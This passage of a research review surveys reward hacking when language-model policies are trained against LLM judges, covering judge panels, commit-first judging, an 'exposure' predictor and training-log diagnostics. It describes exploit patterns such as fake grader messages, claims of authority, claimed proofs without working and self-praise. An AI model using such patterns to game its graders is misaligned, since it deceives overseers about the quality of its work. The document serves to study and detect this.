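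#### Two reinforcement-learning runs that disagree

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes a Google DeepMind team's use of reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. When the team trained a single policy against a language-model judge, the judge's reward kept rising, but true accuracy rose only briefly and then fell. This happened in every set-up they tried without a second model to criticise the answers. Because the answers at first became both more convincing and more correct, a check early in training could have been reassuring.

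In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a training run in which no exploit appeared. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps, using a reference-free judge with 26 billion parameters that returned the probability that an answer was correct. As a hidden anchor, the training code also checked every answer against the answer key but gave the result zero weight in the reward. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. On a separate set of 500 problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, practically the same as when the answer key supplied the reward.

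They then trained on problems that the starting model mostly failed. Accuracy on these was only 17%, so the gap could have reached 0.83. The judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout training and recognised about 65% of correct ones. Putting these figures into the formula gives 0.83 × 0.095 − 0.17 × 0.35, a gap of about 0.02. (The judge's average probability of 0.28 was further from the truth, because it often gave wrong answers some credit without accepting them.)

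The judge's unusual output layer probably doesn't explain the difference from Zhou's result, because in the first experiment an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model also scored the policy below its true accuracy. Two other differences could matter. Both judges were about 15 times the size of the policy, whereas Zhou's model judged itself, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy was free to reason. The result is weak evidence that large judges are safe, because each reward was tested with only one seed, the runs were short and the company was testing its own product. It does show that $1-p$ is a poor forecast of the gap.

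### Would several judges catch the errors?

Judges from the Llama and Gemma families accepted many of the same wrong answers as the judge used to train Zhou's policy, and the larger Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of them. This suggests that the policy had not merely exploited a quirk of its own judge.

Zhou tried a strict panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did. After self-play, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers in the most favourable run and 65% on average. In that most favourable run, the strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so the other two rejected almost none of the wrong answers it accepted. Using the panel as the training reward was no better. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 73% for the panel and from 56% to 85% for a Qwen3-14B judge outside it.

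#### The shared-cue argument

Cai and colleagues found that a plausible explanation makes many judges more lenient, even when nobody is training a model against them. Zhou's proof covers the case where all the judges on a panel respond to such a cue.

Suppose that each wrong answer has some level of plausibility $s$, and that judge $i$ accepts it with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises. Once $s$ is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent. The panel may combine them by any rule in which an extra acceptance never turns a pass into a fail, and in which it passes any answer that every judge accepts. Majority voting and unanimity both qualify. Since the panel passes an answer at least as often as all the judges accept it, its acceptance probability $h(s)$ satisfies

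$$h(s) \ge \prod_i q_i(s).$$

$h(s)$ also never falls as $s$ rises, so making an answer more plausible never lowers its chance of being accepted by the panel. If sufficiently plausible answers bring every $q_i$ close to 1, $h$ also approaches 1. With three judges that each accept 50% of wrong answers, a panel that must be unanimous accepts 12.5%. Once the policy has learned to write answers that each judge accepts 95% of the time, the panel accepts 86%.

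The shared cue also weakens the panel before any training. Suppose half the wrong answers are plausible, and each of the three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but in this example they accept 36.5% because they tend to be fooled by the same ones. In Zhou's data, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their errors had been independent.

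The proof assumes that the judges respond only to plausibility, so it doesn't cover a judge that runs the code, for example. It also assumes that every $q_i$ approaches 1. If one judge never accepts more than 20% of wrong answers, however plausible they are, then a panel that must be unanimous never accepts more than 20% either.

#### How much do judges' errors overlap?

Two studies of judges outside training found a large overlap, though neither tested whether plausibility causes it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. They converted it into an equivalent number of independent judges,

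$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

With $n = 10$ and $\bar\rho = 0.206$, this formula gives about 3.5 effective votes. Three much more accurate judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families and got 2.2. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

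Mixing very different judges may help more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open ones. Adding five open judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three frontier judges from different companies was more accurate (93.3%) than that of the mixed panel (91.5%), because the open judges were often wrong.

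### Making the judge commit to an answer first

As a first remedy, Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the policy's answer when uncertain. The judge could see that answer while solving the problem. On 128 test questions, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced by self-play.

The second attempt required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. The judge was still Qwen3-4B and the policy's answer was still visible, but the judge's own answer was now correct 97% of the time.

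If a judge works out its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the share of problems it gets wrong, which was about 7% for this judge. The 71.9% rate in the first attempt means that the answer on the page was influencing the judge's verdict.

Withholding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers on the full test set and 97% of correct answers. Zhou then used this version as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy again did not improve.

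The method also worked on the Gemma policy's exploits. Qwen3-4B accepted over 60% of the wrong answers as an ordinary judge, but at most 1% when it solved the problems first. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens, while the version that solved the problems had reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens.

#### When does committing first fail?

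The final answers must be easy to match, as they are in arithmetic, where correct solutions to a problem end in the same number. Two good essays may have nothing in common. Zhou suggests that a judge might instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this for future work.

The judge must also be able to solve the task. In Zhou's code experiment, committing first reduced the gap for the 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.378 to 0.227. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637.

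Even a capable judge can reward wrong answers if it makes the same mistakes as the policy. A judge that solves 93% of problems overall may solve far fewer of the ones the policy gets wrong, and if both reach the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like evidence that the answer is correct.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, shows this happening in code. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 versions of a small Python function over 12 rounds, and the search kept the two best-scoring versions from each round as the starting point for the next. Half the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Gozel counted the versions that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests:

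| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge commits first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parse a written duration | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the faulty programs merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for giving full marks. Having the judge commit to its own solution first removed the problem, and that solution was correct. On the second task, the judge committed to a parser that accepted badly formed durations. In one run, the population of programs ended with a hidden-test score of 0.667, the same as the judge's own solution, while the average score used for selection was 0.99.

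Gozel suggests a quick check before using the method: having the judge solve a few tasks and scoring its solutions with hidden tests. Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts, which is consistent with the bad result on that task. But it solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its perfect result there may have depended partly on which solution it happened to commit to. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of the 96 programs. The study covers four small tasks, two of which were too easy to reveal any problem. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

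Few developers seem to use the method so far. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations from eight popular evaluation frameworks, and none required the judge to commit to an answer first. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem step by step with the answer being judged already in view, much like the instruction under which Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

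## Which of a judge's flaws will a policy exploit first?

Su used GPT-4o as the judge in 12 runs. It had the same weaknesses in every run, but only one policy learned to exploit them. Predicting what a policy will learn therefore requires knowing both the judge's flaws and how often the policy produces the patterns that the judge wrongly accepts.

The judge's overall accuracy is also a poor predictor. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with GRPO. A program compared each answer with the reference answer, and a judge reviewed the answers the program rejected. With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the program alone.

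Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. In a test on answers that the program had rejected, the judge recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were correct more often. But the policy learned to exploit the improved judge and peaked at 55.6%.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a quantity that a developer can measure before training. They call it exposure:

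$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{frequency} \times \text{FPR}.$$

A pattern's exposure is $N$ × frequency × FPR, where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, frequency is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. If the policy generates 256 responses per step, 2% of them consist of the pattern and the judge accepts half of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 2.56 rewarded responses per step. A pattern that the judge always accepts but that occurs only once in 10,000 responses has an exposure of 0.0256, a hundredth of that.

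Lyu and colleagues hypothesize that the policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. If a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times before it spreads, the one that reaches that number soonest should spread first.

### Teaching a policy bad habits on purpose

This was tested on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge could see the reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A program also checked every answer, which provided a hidden standard for comparison with the judge's verdicts.

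The study covers 14 families of patterns that contain no attempt to solve the problem, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. They include stray punctuation, gibberish, bare claims that the answer is correct, fake messages to the grader, and the opening words of a solution with nothing after them.

Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 sampled responses belonged to any of the families, so the exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, rotating each pattern's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%. This changed a pattern's frequency but not its false-positive rate with a given judge, so they could separate the two factors.

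Before training, they measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems and each policy's frequencies on 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number that one training run produces. The 36 main runs were:

- 24 runs that combined four judges, three policies, and hard or easy problems
- nine runs with three further judges, on hard problems only
- three control runs with a policy that had not learned the patterns

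Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong but accepted responses showing that pattern rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

### How good were the predictions?

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the frequency. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six of these runs and the highest frequency in two, but in five it had neither.

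Exposure also predicted the timing. Lyu and colleagues fitted the step $t$ at which exploitation began to the exposure $x$:

$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x.$$

Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time. For the exposure of 2.56 in the example above, the formula gives step 107, with a 90% range from about 57 to 200. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, although rarer patterns might have spread in a longer run.

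The false-positive rate alone was still useful. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the original four judges, it ranked the exploited one higher 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. One small judge, xVerify-0.5B, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of the problems, and no policy exploited it. A low false-positive rate on every known pattern protects well against those patterns, whatever the policy tends to write.

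Exposure may also explain the puzzling result from Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges and found that the fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, all three policies exploited the fine-tuned judge. Only one policy exploited the original judge, and only that policy had a pattern with exposure above 1.92.

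#### Tests with fewer planted examples

The 12 successful predictions are not fully independent, because the runs share three starting policies. The planted patterns also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident.

Lyu and colleagues addressed both problems with six further runs. Each used its own starting policy, with only two patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure would give a different prediction from either the false-positive rate or the frequency, and recorded their predictions in advance. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs. The table gives one run for each pair of patterns.

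| Pattern | Frequency | Accepted by judge | Exposure | Took off at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1:** claim of authority | 2.2% | 61% | 3.37 | 50 |
| **Run 1:** claimed proof with no working | 0.4% | 90% | 0.89 | 70 |
| **Run 2:** lone punctuation mark | 2.6% | 69% | 4.55 | 40 |
| **Run 2:** opening words of a solution | 0.6% | 86% | 1.24 | 170 |
| **Run 3:** claimed proof with no working | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
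| **Run 3:** fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if the leading pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times the runner-up's, so the runs provide little evidence about what happens when two patterns have nearly equal exposure. Exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, which is early but still within the formula's predicted range.

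#### Blocking one pattern

A developer who finds an exploit might add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which the policy had not exploited, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the exploited pattern. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

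#### From planted to natural patterns

It's less clear how often a policy would find such patterns without planting. The three control runs showed no exploitation. If the timing formula held at the natural frequency, a policy would take more than 10,000 steps to exploit even a judge that accepted every pattern. But that estimate is far outside the range of the data, and Huang and colleagues' larger policy found an exploit without planting. A larger policy may start with different habits or discover patterns outside the 14 families.

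### Why exploits took hold only on hard prompts

Twelve pairs of runs used the same judge and starting policy and differed only in the problems. One run in each pair used hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the other used easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

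Group normalisation can account for this. Suppose that the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, giving 1 to accepted responses and 0 to the rest. The group mean is $q$, so an accepted response is $1-q$ above it. The training code here divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which makes it $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. The advantage of an accepted response is then

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

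Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. The same accepted exploit therefore received an advantage of about 1.87 on a hard problem and 0.70 on an easy one.

Rejections widen the difference. A rejected response has an advantage of $-\sqrt{7q/(8(1-q))}$, so the penalty is mild when most of the group has failed and severe when most has succeeded. The last row of the table below is for a pattern that the judge accepts half the time.

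| | Hard problems ($q = 0.2$) | Easy problems ($q = 0.64$) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted response | +1.87 | +0.70 |
| Rejected response | −0.47 | −1.25 |
| Average for the pattern | +0.70 | −0.27 |

On easy problems, the update discourages this pattern on average, because the judge accepts ordinary attempts more often than the exploit. A pattern gains only if its false-positive rate is higher than $q$. Lyu and colleagues tried a second score that multiplies frequency by this expected advantage, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%). The rule also explains their one wrong prediction among the blocked runs. The judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems but accepted 26% of all the policy's responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage and didn't spread.

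Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, which showed no exploit, fits this too. Their judge accepted about 19% of all answers but under 10% of the wrong ones, so a typical wrong answer scored below the group average. To exploit the judge, the policy would have needed to find a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepted about twice as often as other wrong answers.

Difficulty would still affect the advantage without the division by the standard deviation. An accepted response would have an advantage of 0.8 on the hard problems and 0.36 on the easy ones. But Lyu and colleagues' hard and easy problems came from different mixes of two datasets, so something other than difficulty may have contributed to the difference.

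Difficulty can also make a model more likely to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzle games with deliberate loopholes and found that, in most cases, the models used the loopholes more often as the games got harder. The experiment involved no training, so advantages can't explain the increase. During training, a policy with this tendency would try exploits more often on hard prompts and also receive a larger advantage for each success.

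### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In runs 1 and 2 in the table, the second pattern rose sharply later and had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was well below 1.92.

The rule about $q$ explains this. At the start of run 1, the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses, so both patterns scored above average, and the more frequent one spread first. As it filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards its 61%, and its advantage shrank towards zero. The rarer pattern, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, still scored above average.

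In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy later switched to a new exploit, and each time the judge accepted the new pattern more often than the old one. This can happen only if the policy still occasionally produces the pattern that the judge accepts more often. In another run with the same pair of patterns as run 1, the claimed proofs disappeared from the policy's responses, and the claims of authority remained dominant. A flaw that makes the judge accept a pattern nearly every time is therefore worth fixing even if another flaw has a higher exposure, because the policy may switch to exploiting it later.

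### Biases that can accompany a good answer

Lyu and colleagues' patterns take the place of an answer. Headings, a friendly tone and extra length are different, because a response can have them and also be right. The experiments by Wang and colleagues that added a bonus to a judge's score cover this case. Their set-up is called CHERRL, for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL, and its reward is

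$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b.$$

One judge grades the response against a rubric, which gives $J_{\text{unbiased}}$. A second judge checks only for the chosen feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The bonus size, $\alpha$, was 0.5 in the main runs. "Unbiased" means only that the first judge's score excludes this bonus, and that judge may still have biases of its own. In a small check, its scores differed from two researchers' scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

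Because the training log records the two parts separately, Wang and colleagues could estimate when hacking began. They looked for the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of top-scoring responses with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The estimate served partly as a reference for testing a detector that reads training logs.

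#### What made a bias easy to find?

The onset varied from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how often the feature occurred together with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They measured this with an odds ratio:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{g/(1-g)}{p/(1-p)}.$$

A response counts as good if its unbiased score is above 0.5. The share of good responses that have the feature is $g$, and the share of poor ones that have it is $p$. If 20% of good responses and 10% of poor ones had a friendly closing line, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio would be 2.25. The feature is more common in good responses than in poor ones if the ratio is above 1, and less common if it is below 1.

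| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | Warm or polite phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

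Within each task, the higher the odds ratio, the earlier the onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good responses becomes more frequent as those responses do, because the update reinforces the whole response. By the time the policy can benefit much from the bonus, it already produces the feature often.

The table covers only six runs, and the pattern is less stable than it looks. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held. But with both bonuses, the format bias had the higher odds ratio and the later onset. With a bonus of 0.3, the format bias had a ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, while the word bias on medical questions had a ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133. These runs used different tasks, so the comparison may not be fair, but it counts against a general rule.

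Frequency is another possible explanation. The second judge rewards the feature nearly every time it appears, so by Lyu and colleagues' reasoning the most common feature should spread first. Self-praise is probably both rare in a model's ordinary responses and more common in poor ones. Wang and colleagues found no hacking in two settings, warm phrases in instruction-following and a fixed format for medical answers, and they attribute this to rarity. They don't compare when hacking began with how common each feature was at the start, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

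A larger bonus brought the onset forward, but less than proportionally. On medical questions, more than tripling the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the word bias from step 133 to step 70, and that of the format bias only from step 316 to step 262. Once the policy had found the format bias, the feature's share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The format was harder to produce than the other features. When Wang and colleagues asked the starting model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

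Self-praise, the bias that took longest to find, did the most damage. Training without a bonus raised the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With a bonus for either of the other two biases, it ended slightly above 42.8. Self-praise also did the most harm on the instruction-following benchmark.

### Would a policy find verbosity early?

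Neither study included a judge that favours longer answers, so any answer is an inference. In open-ended tasks, where longer responses are often better, the odds ratio for length would be above 1, and Wang and colleagues' result would suggest early discovery. Frequency points the same way, since nearly every group contains some responses that are longer than others, and the policy doesn't have to stumble on anything unusual. (Exposure itself doesn't carry over neatly, because it counts responses that either are or aren't an exploit, and length is a matter of degree.)

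If this is right, it would be hard to see when the problem starts. Responses would get longer at first partly because the policy was learning to give more complete answers, which the judge should reward. Padding would come later, with no obvious break in the length curve.

The inference depends on the task. In mathematics, wrong answers are often longer than right ones, which would put the odds ratio below 1 and make the policy slower to exploit a length bias. The same may be true of tasks with precise instructions, where padding can break a rule. A developer could check this by comparing the lengths of good and poor responses in the first few dozen training steps, using a measure of quality that doesn't favour length.

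## What can the judge's scores and the rollouts reveal during training?

A developer can look for signs of a biased judge in the training log if it records the step, the prompt, the full response and the raw judge score for every rollout. The raw scores are needed because advantages can stay the same when a group's mean and spread change. For example, the earlier group had scores of 7.3, 7.1, 5.2 and 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 9. If the judge gives a group 8.98, 8.96, 8.77 and 8.69 a thousand steps later, the mean has risen from 6.0 to 8.85 and the scores are ten times closer together, but the advantages are still +1.05, +0.89, −0.65 and −1.30.

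Advantages average zero in every group, so a plot of their mean is flat whether the judge's scores drift, saturate or stay the same. If the reward has several parts, such as a correctness check and a judge's score, the log should record each part separately. It should also record which judge model and prompt produced each score.

### What should a developer plot?

The judge's mean score rises both in successful runs and in runs where the model hacks the reward. Other statistics from the same log narrow down the possible causes of a rise.

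| Pattern in the raw scores | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Mean rises steadily | Better answers, a growing exploit, easier prompts or a more lenient judge |
| Mean jumps within a short stretch of training | A newly discovered exploit, or a change to the judge or the prompts |
| Spread within groups shrinks | Rollouts becoming alike, or scores bunching at the top of the scale |
| More responses get the maximum score | Prompts that the policy has mastered, or a flaw that it has |
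| Top-scoring responses start to share wording | A useful template, or an exploit beginning to spread |
| More ties at low scores | Prompts that are too hard, or a judge that can't tell weak answers apart |

Tracking the mean score on a fixed set of prompts rules out easier prompts as the cause of a higher mean. The standard deviation of a whole batch mixes differences between prompts with differences between rollouts for the same prompt. Only the second kind affects the advantages, so the useful figure is the standard deviation within each prompt's group of rollouts, averaged over groups.

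An exploit can show up in the highest scores long before it noticeably changes the mean. Suppose ordinary responses average 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2% of them score at least 0.99. If an exploit that always scores 1 makes up 1% of all responses, it raises the mean by only 0.004, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. But it accounts for a third of the responses that score at least 0.99, so someone who read 20 of those would see it six or seven times on average. Wang and colleagues used the same cut-off of 0.99 to estimate when hacking began, and ignored steps with fewer than 20 responses above it.

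### Do ties matter?

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) defines two statistics for how often a judge gives rollouts in the same group identical scores. The tie rate is the share of pairs of rollouts within a group that have identical scores, averaged over groups. The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which every rollout has the same score.

In one example, six of eight rollouts score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, and the six equal scores account for 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. The group still produces an update because its scores aren't all equal. The six tied rollouts each get an advantage of +0.47, the rollout that scored 0.6 gets −0.28, and the one that scored 0 gets −2.56. The policy mostly learns to avoid the worst answer, and it learns nothing about which of the six is best.

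Zhang and colleagues tested whether fewer ties lead to better policies. They trained two policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a 3-billion-parameter judge or the larger gpt-oss-20b. The judge graded each rubric criterion separately, using either true/false labels or a scale from 0 to 10. A stronger model then graded the trained policies.

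Ratings from 0 to 10 lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, they also produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.032 on a 0-to-1 scale. With the smaller judge, they did so in only three of eight. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

gpt-oss-20b's measured accuracy was lower on the finer scale than with true/false verdicts in all four settings. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a slightly wrong rating earns partial credit and a wrong true/false verdict earns none.

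Other results from the same study count against using the tie rate as a target. When the smaller judge gave its verdict before its explanation rather than after, ties became more common in all four settings, rising from 38.0% to 45.5% in one. Yet the policies scored higher in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. If so, the judge distinguished between more rollouts when it explained first, but more of those distinctions were wrong.

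In another setting, gpt-oss-20b gave verdicts with no explanation at all. The tie rate doubled to 69.4% and the uniform-group rate rose from 6.2% to 38.8%, while the policy's test scores hardly changed. (The tie figures cover one run per setting and only the first 80 steps.)

The tie rate measures how many distinctions the judge makes, but it is little evidence of whether they are right. A sudden change in the tie rate is still worth investigating. If the tied responses are nearly identical, the policy has probably stopped exploring. If they differ but all score close to the maximum, the judge's scale has too little room at the top to separate them. Expected scores almost never tie exactly, so a developer using them should count scores within a small tolerance, such as 0.01, as tied.

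### How much of a rising score goes with length?

A regression can estimate how many points the judge's scores rise with each extra 100 tokens or each extra heading. It should compare only responses to the same prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens, with scores of 0.80 and 0.84, and a hard prompt has responses of 500 and 600 tokens, with scores of 0.40 and 0.44. Within each prompt, the score rises by 0.04 points per 100 tokens. But a line fitted to all four responses falls by 0.09 points per 100 tokens, because the hard prompt has longer responses and lower scores.

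This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, affected the analysis in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When the researchers pooled all prompts, responses that met more of the rubric seemed to contain as many false claims as other responses, or fewer. After they subtracted each prompt's average across checkpoints, meeting more of the rubric was associated with more false claims.

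For a GRPO log, the groups already provide the right comparison:

1. Take all the rollouts from a window of, say, 20 training steps. For each one, record the raw score $r$, the length $L$ in hundreds of tokens, the number of headings and bullet points $F$, and the number of causal connectors per 100 tokens $C$. (A plain count of connectors would mostly measure length again.)
2. Subtract the group's mean from each of these four numbers.
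3. Pool the groups and find the slopes that best fit

$$r_i - \bar r = b_L (L_i - \bar L) + b_F (F_i - \bar F) + b_C (C_i - \bar C) + e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the part of the score that the three features don't explain.

4. Repeat this for later windows and plot the slopes over time.

Rollouts for the same prompt resemble one another, so the error bars should come from resampling whole prompts, not single responses.

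Suppose the mean score rises from 0.60 to 0.75 while the average length grows from 400 to 700 tokens. If $b_L$ is 0.04 per 100 tokens, the extra 300 tokens account for 0.12 of the 0.15 rise, leaving 0.03 for everything else. This estimate is rough because the slope comes from comparing rollouts at one point in training, whose lengths may differ by much less than 300 tokens, and because the judge may reward the first extra paragraph more than the fifth. The slope may also change during training. If it was 0.02 at the start and 0.04 at the end, the estimate of length's contribution ranges from 0.06 to 0.12.

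#### Reading the slopes

Long answers often have more headings. If the two nearly always occur together, the regression can't separate their effects on the score, and the slopes may vary widely from one window to the next. Fitting length alone avoids this, but the length slope then includes the effect of the headings that come with longer answers. A developer may want to know this combined effect, because the update reinforces the whole response.

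A falling slope can be misleading late in training. In the example at the start of this section, the later scores were ten times closer together. If the rollouts differed in length as much as before, the slope on length would also be a tenth as large. But the advantages haven't changed, so the policy gets the same push towards longer answers. Running the regression on advantages as well as raw scores reveals this.

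Once every rollout has a feature, there is no variation left from which to estimate its slope, so it helps to plot each feature's average level next to its slope.

#### Why a slope isn't proof of bias

A longer answer may score higher because it contains a step that the shorter one left out. In terms of the earlier formula for a biased score, the slope on length is

$$b_L = w + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(q, L)}{\operatorname{var}(L)},$$

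if length is the only feature and the noise is independent of it. Here $w$ is the unearned credit per 100 tokens, and the fraction is how much true quality rises with length. A slope of 0.04 could be all bias or all quality. It could also be a bias of 0.06 partly offset by padding that lowers quality by 0.02. A slope of zero doesn't clear the judge either, because the two terms may cancel.

The same problem affects connectors, which sound and unsound derivations both need. The regression is therefore best for deciding what to test. A developer who finds a steep slope on length can read the groups in which a much longer answer won and check what the extra text adds.

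### Has the judge changed, or the policy?

The mean score can rise without any change in the policy if the judge changes. The company hosting the judge may update it, or a colleague may edit its prompt. MiniMax deliberately adjusted its judge during training, so its scores from before and after an adjustment weren't directly comparable.

A frozen set separates the two causes. Before training, the developer saves a few hundred responses from the starting policy, along with their scores, and has the current judge score them again at every checkpoint. If $J_t(R_s)$ is the average score that the judge at step $t$ gives to the responses written at step $s$, the total rise splits into two parts:

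$$J_t(R_t) - J_0(R_0) = [J_t(R_t) - J_t(R_0)] + [J_t(R_0) - J_0(R_0)].$$

The first bracket compares new and old responses under the same judge, so it measures the change in the policy. The second compares two versions of the judge on the same responses. The old and new responses must answer the same prompts. If the mean score has risen from 0.60 to 0.75, and the judge now gives the frozen responses a mean of 0.64, then 0.04 of the rise comes from the judge and 0.11 from the policy.

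Random variation in the judge's grades limits how small a shift in the average score can be detected. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation by judging each fixed response five times with the same settings. If rescoring typically changes a single response's score by 0.1 in either direction, the average over 500 responses has a standard error of about 0.0045, so a shift of 0.04 would be easy to detect.

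Their study also gives an example of a change that a frozen set would catch. Grading all of a rubric's criteria in one call is cheaper than making a separate call for each. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, single-call grading raised the share of criteria marked as met at every position in the rubric, most of all near the beginning and middle. A team that switched to it halfway through a run could see scores jump.

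If the judge becomes more lenient by the same amount for every response, group normalisation cancels the change and only the plot is misleading. A change that favours a particular style does affect training, but responses from the starting policy may contain too little of that style to reveal it. Adding responses from later checkpoints helps, provided that the old version of the judge is still available to score them. If the scores of the frozen responses don't change at all, this shows that the judge is stable, but it could still have a constant bias.

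### Can an agent find the exploit?

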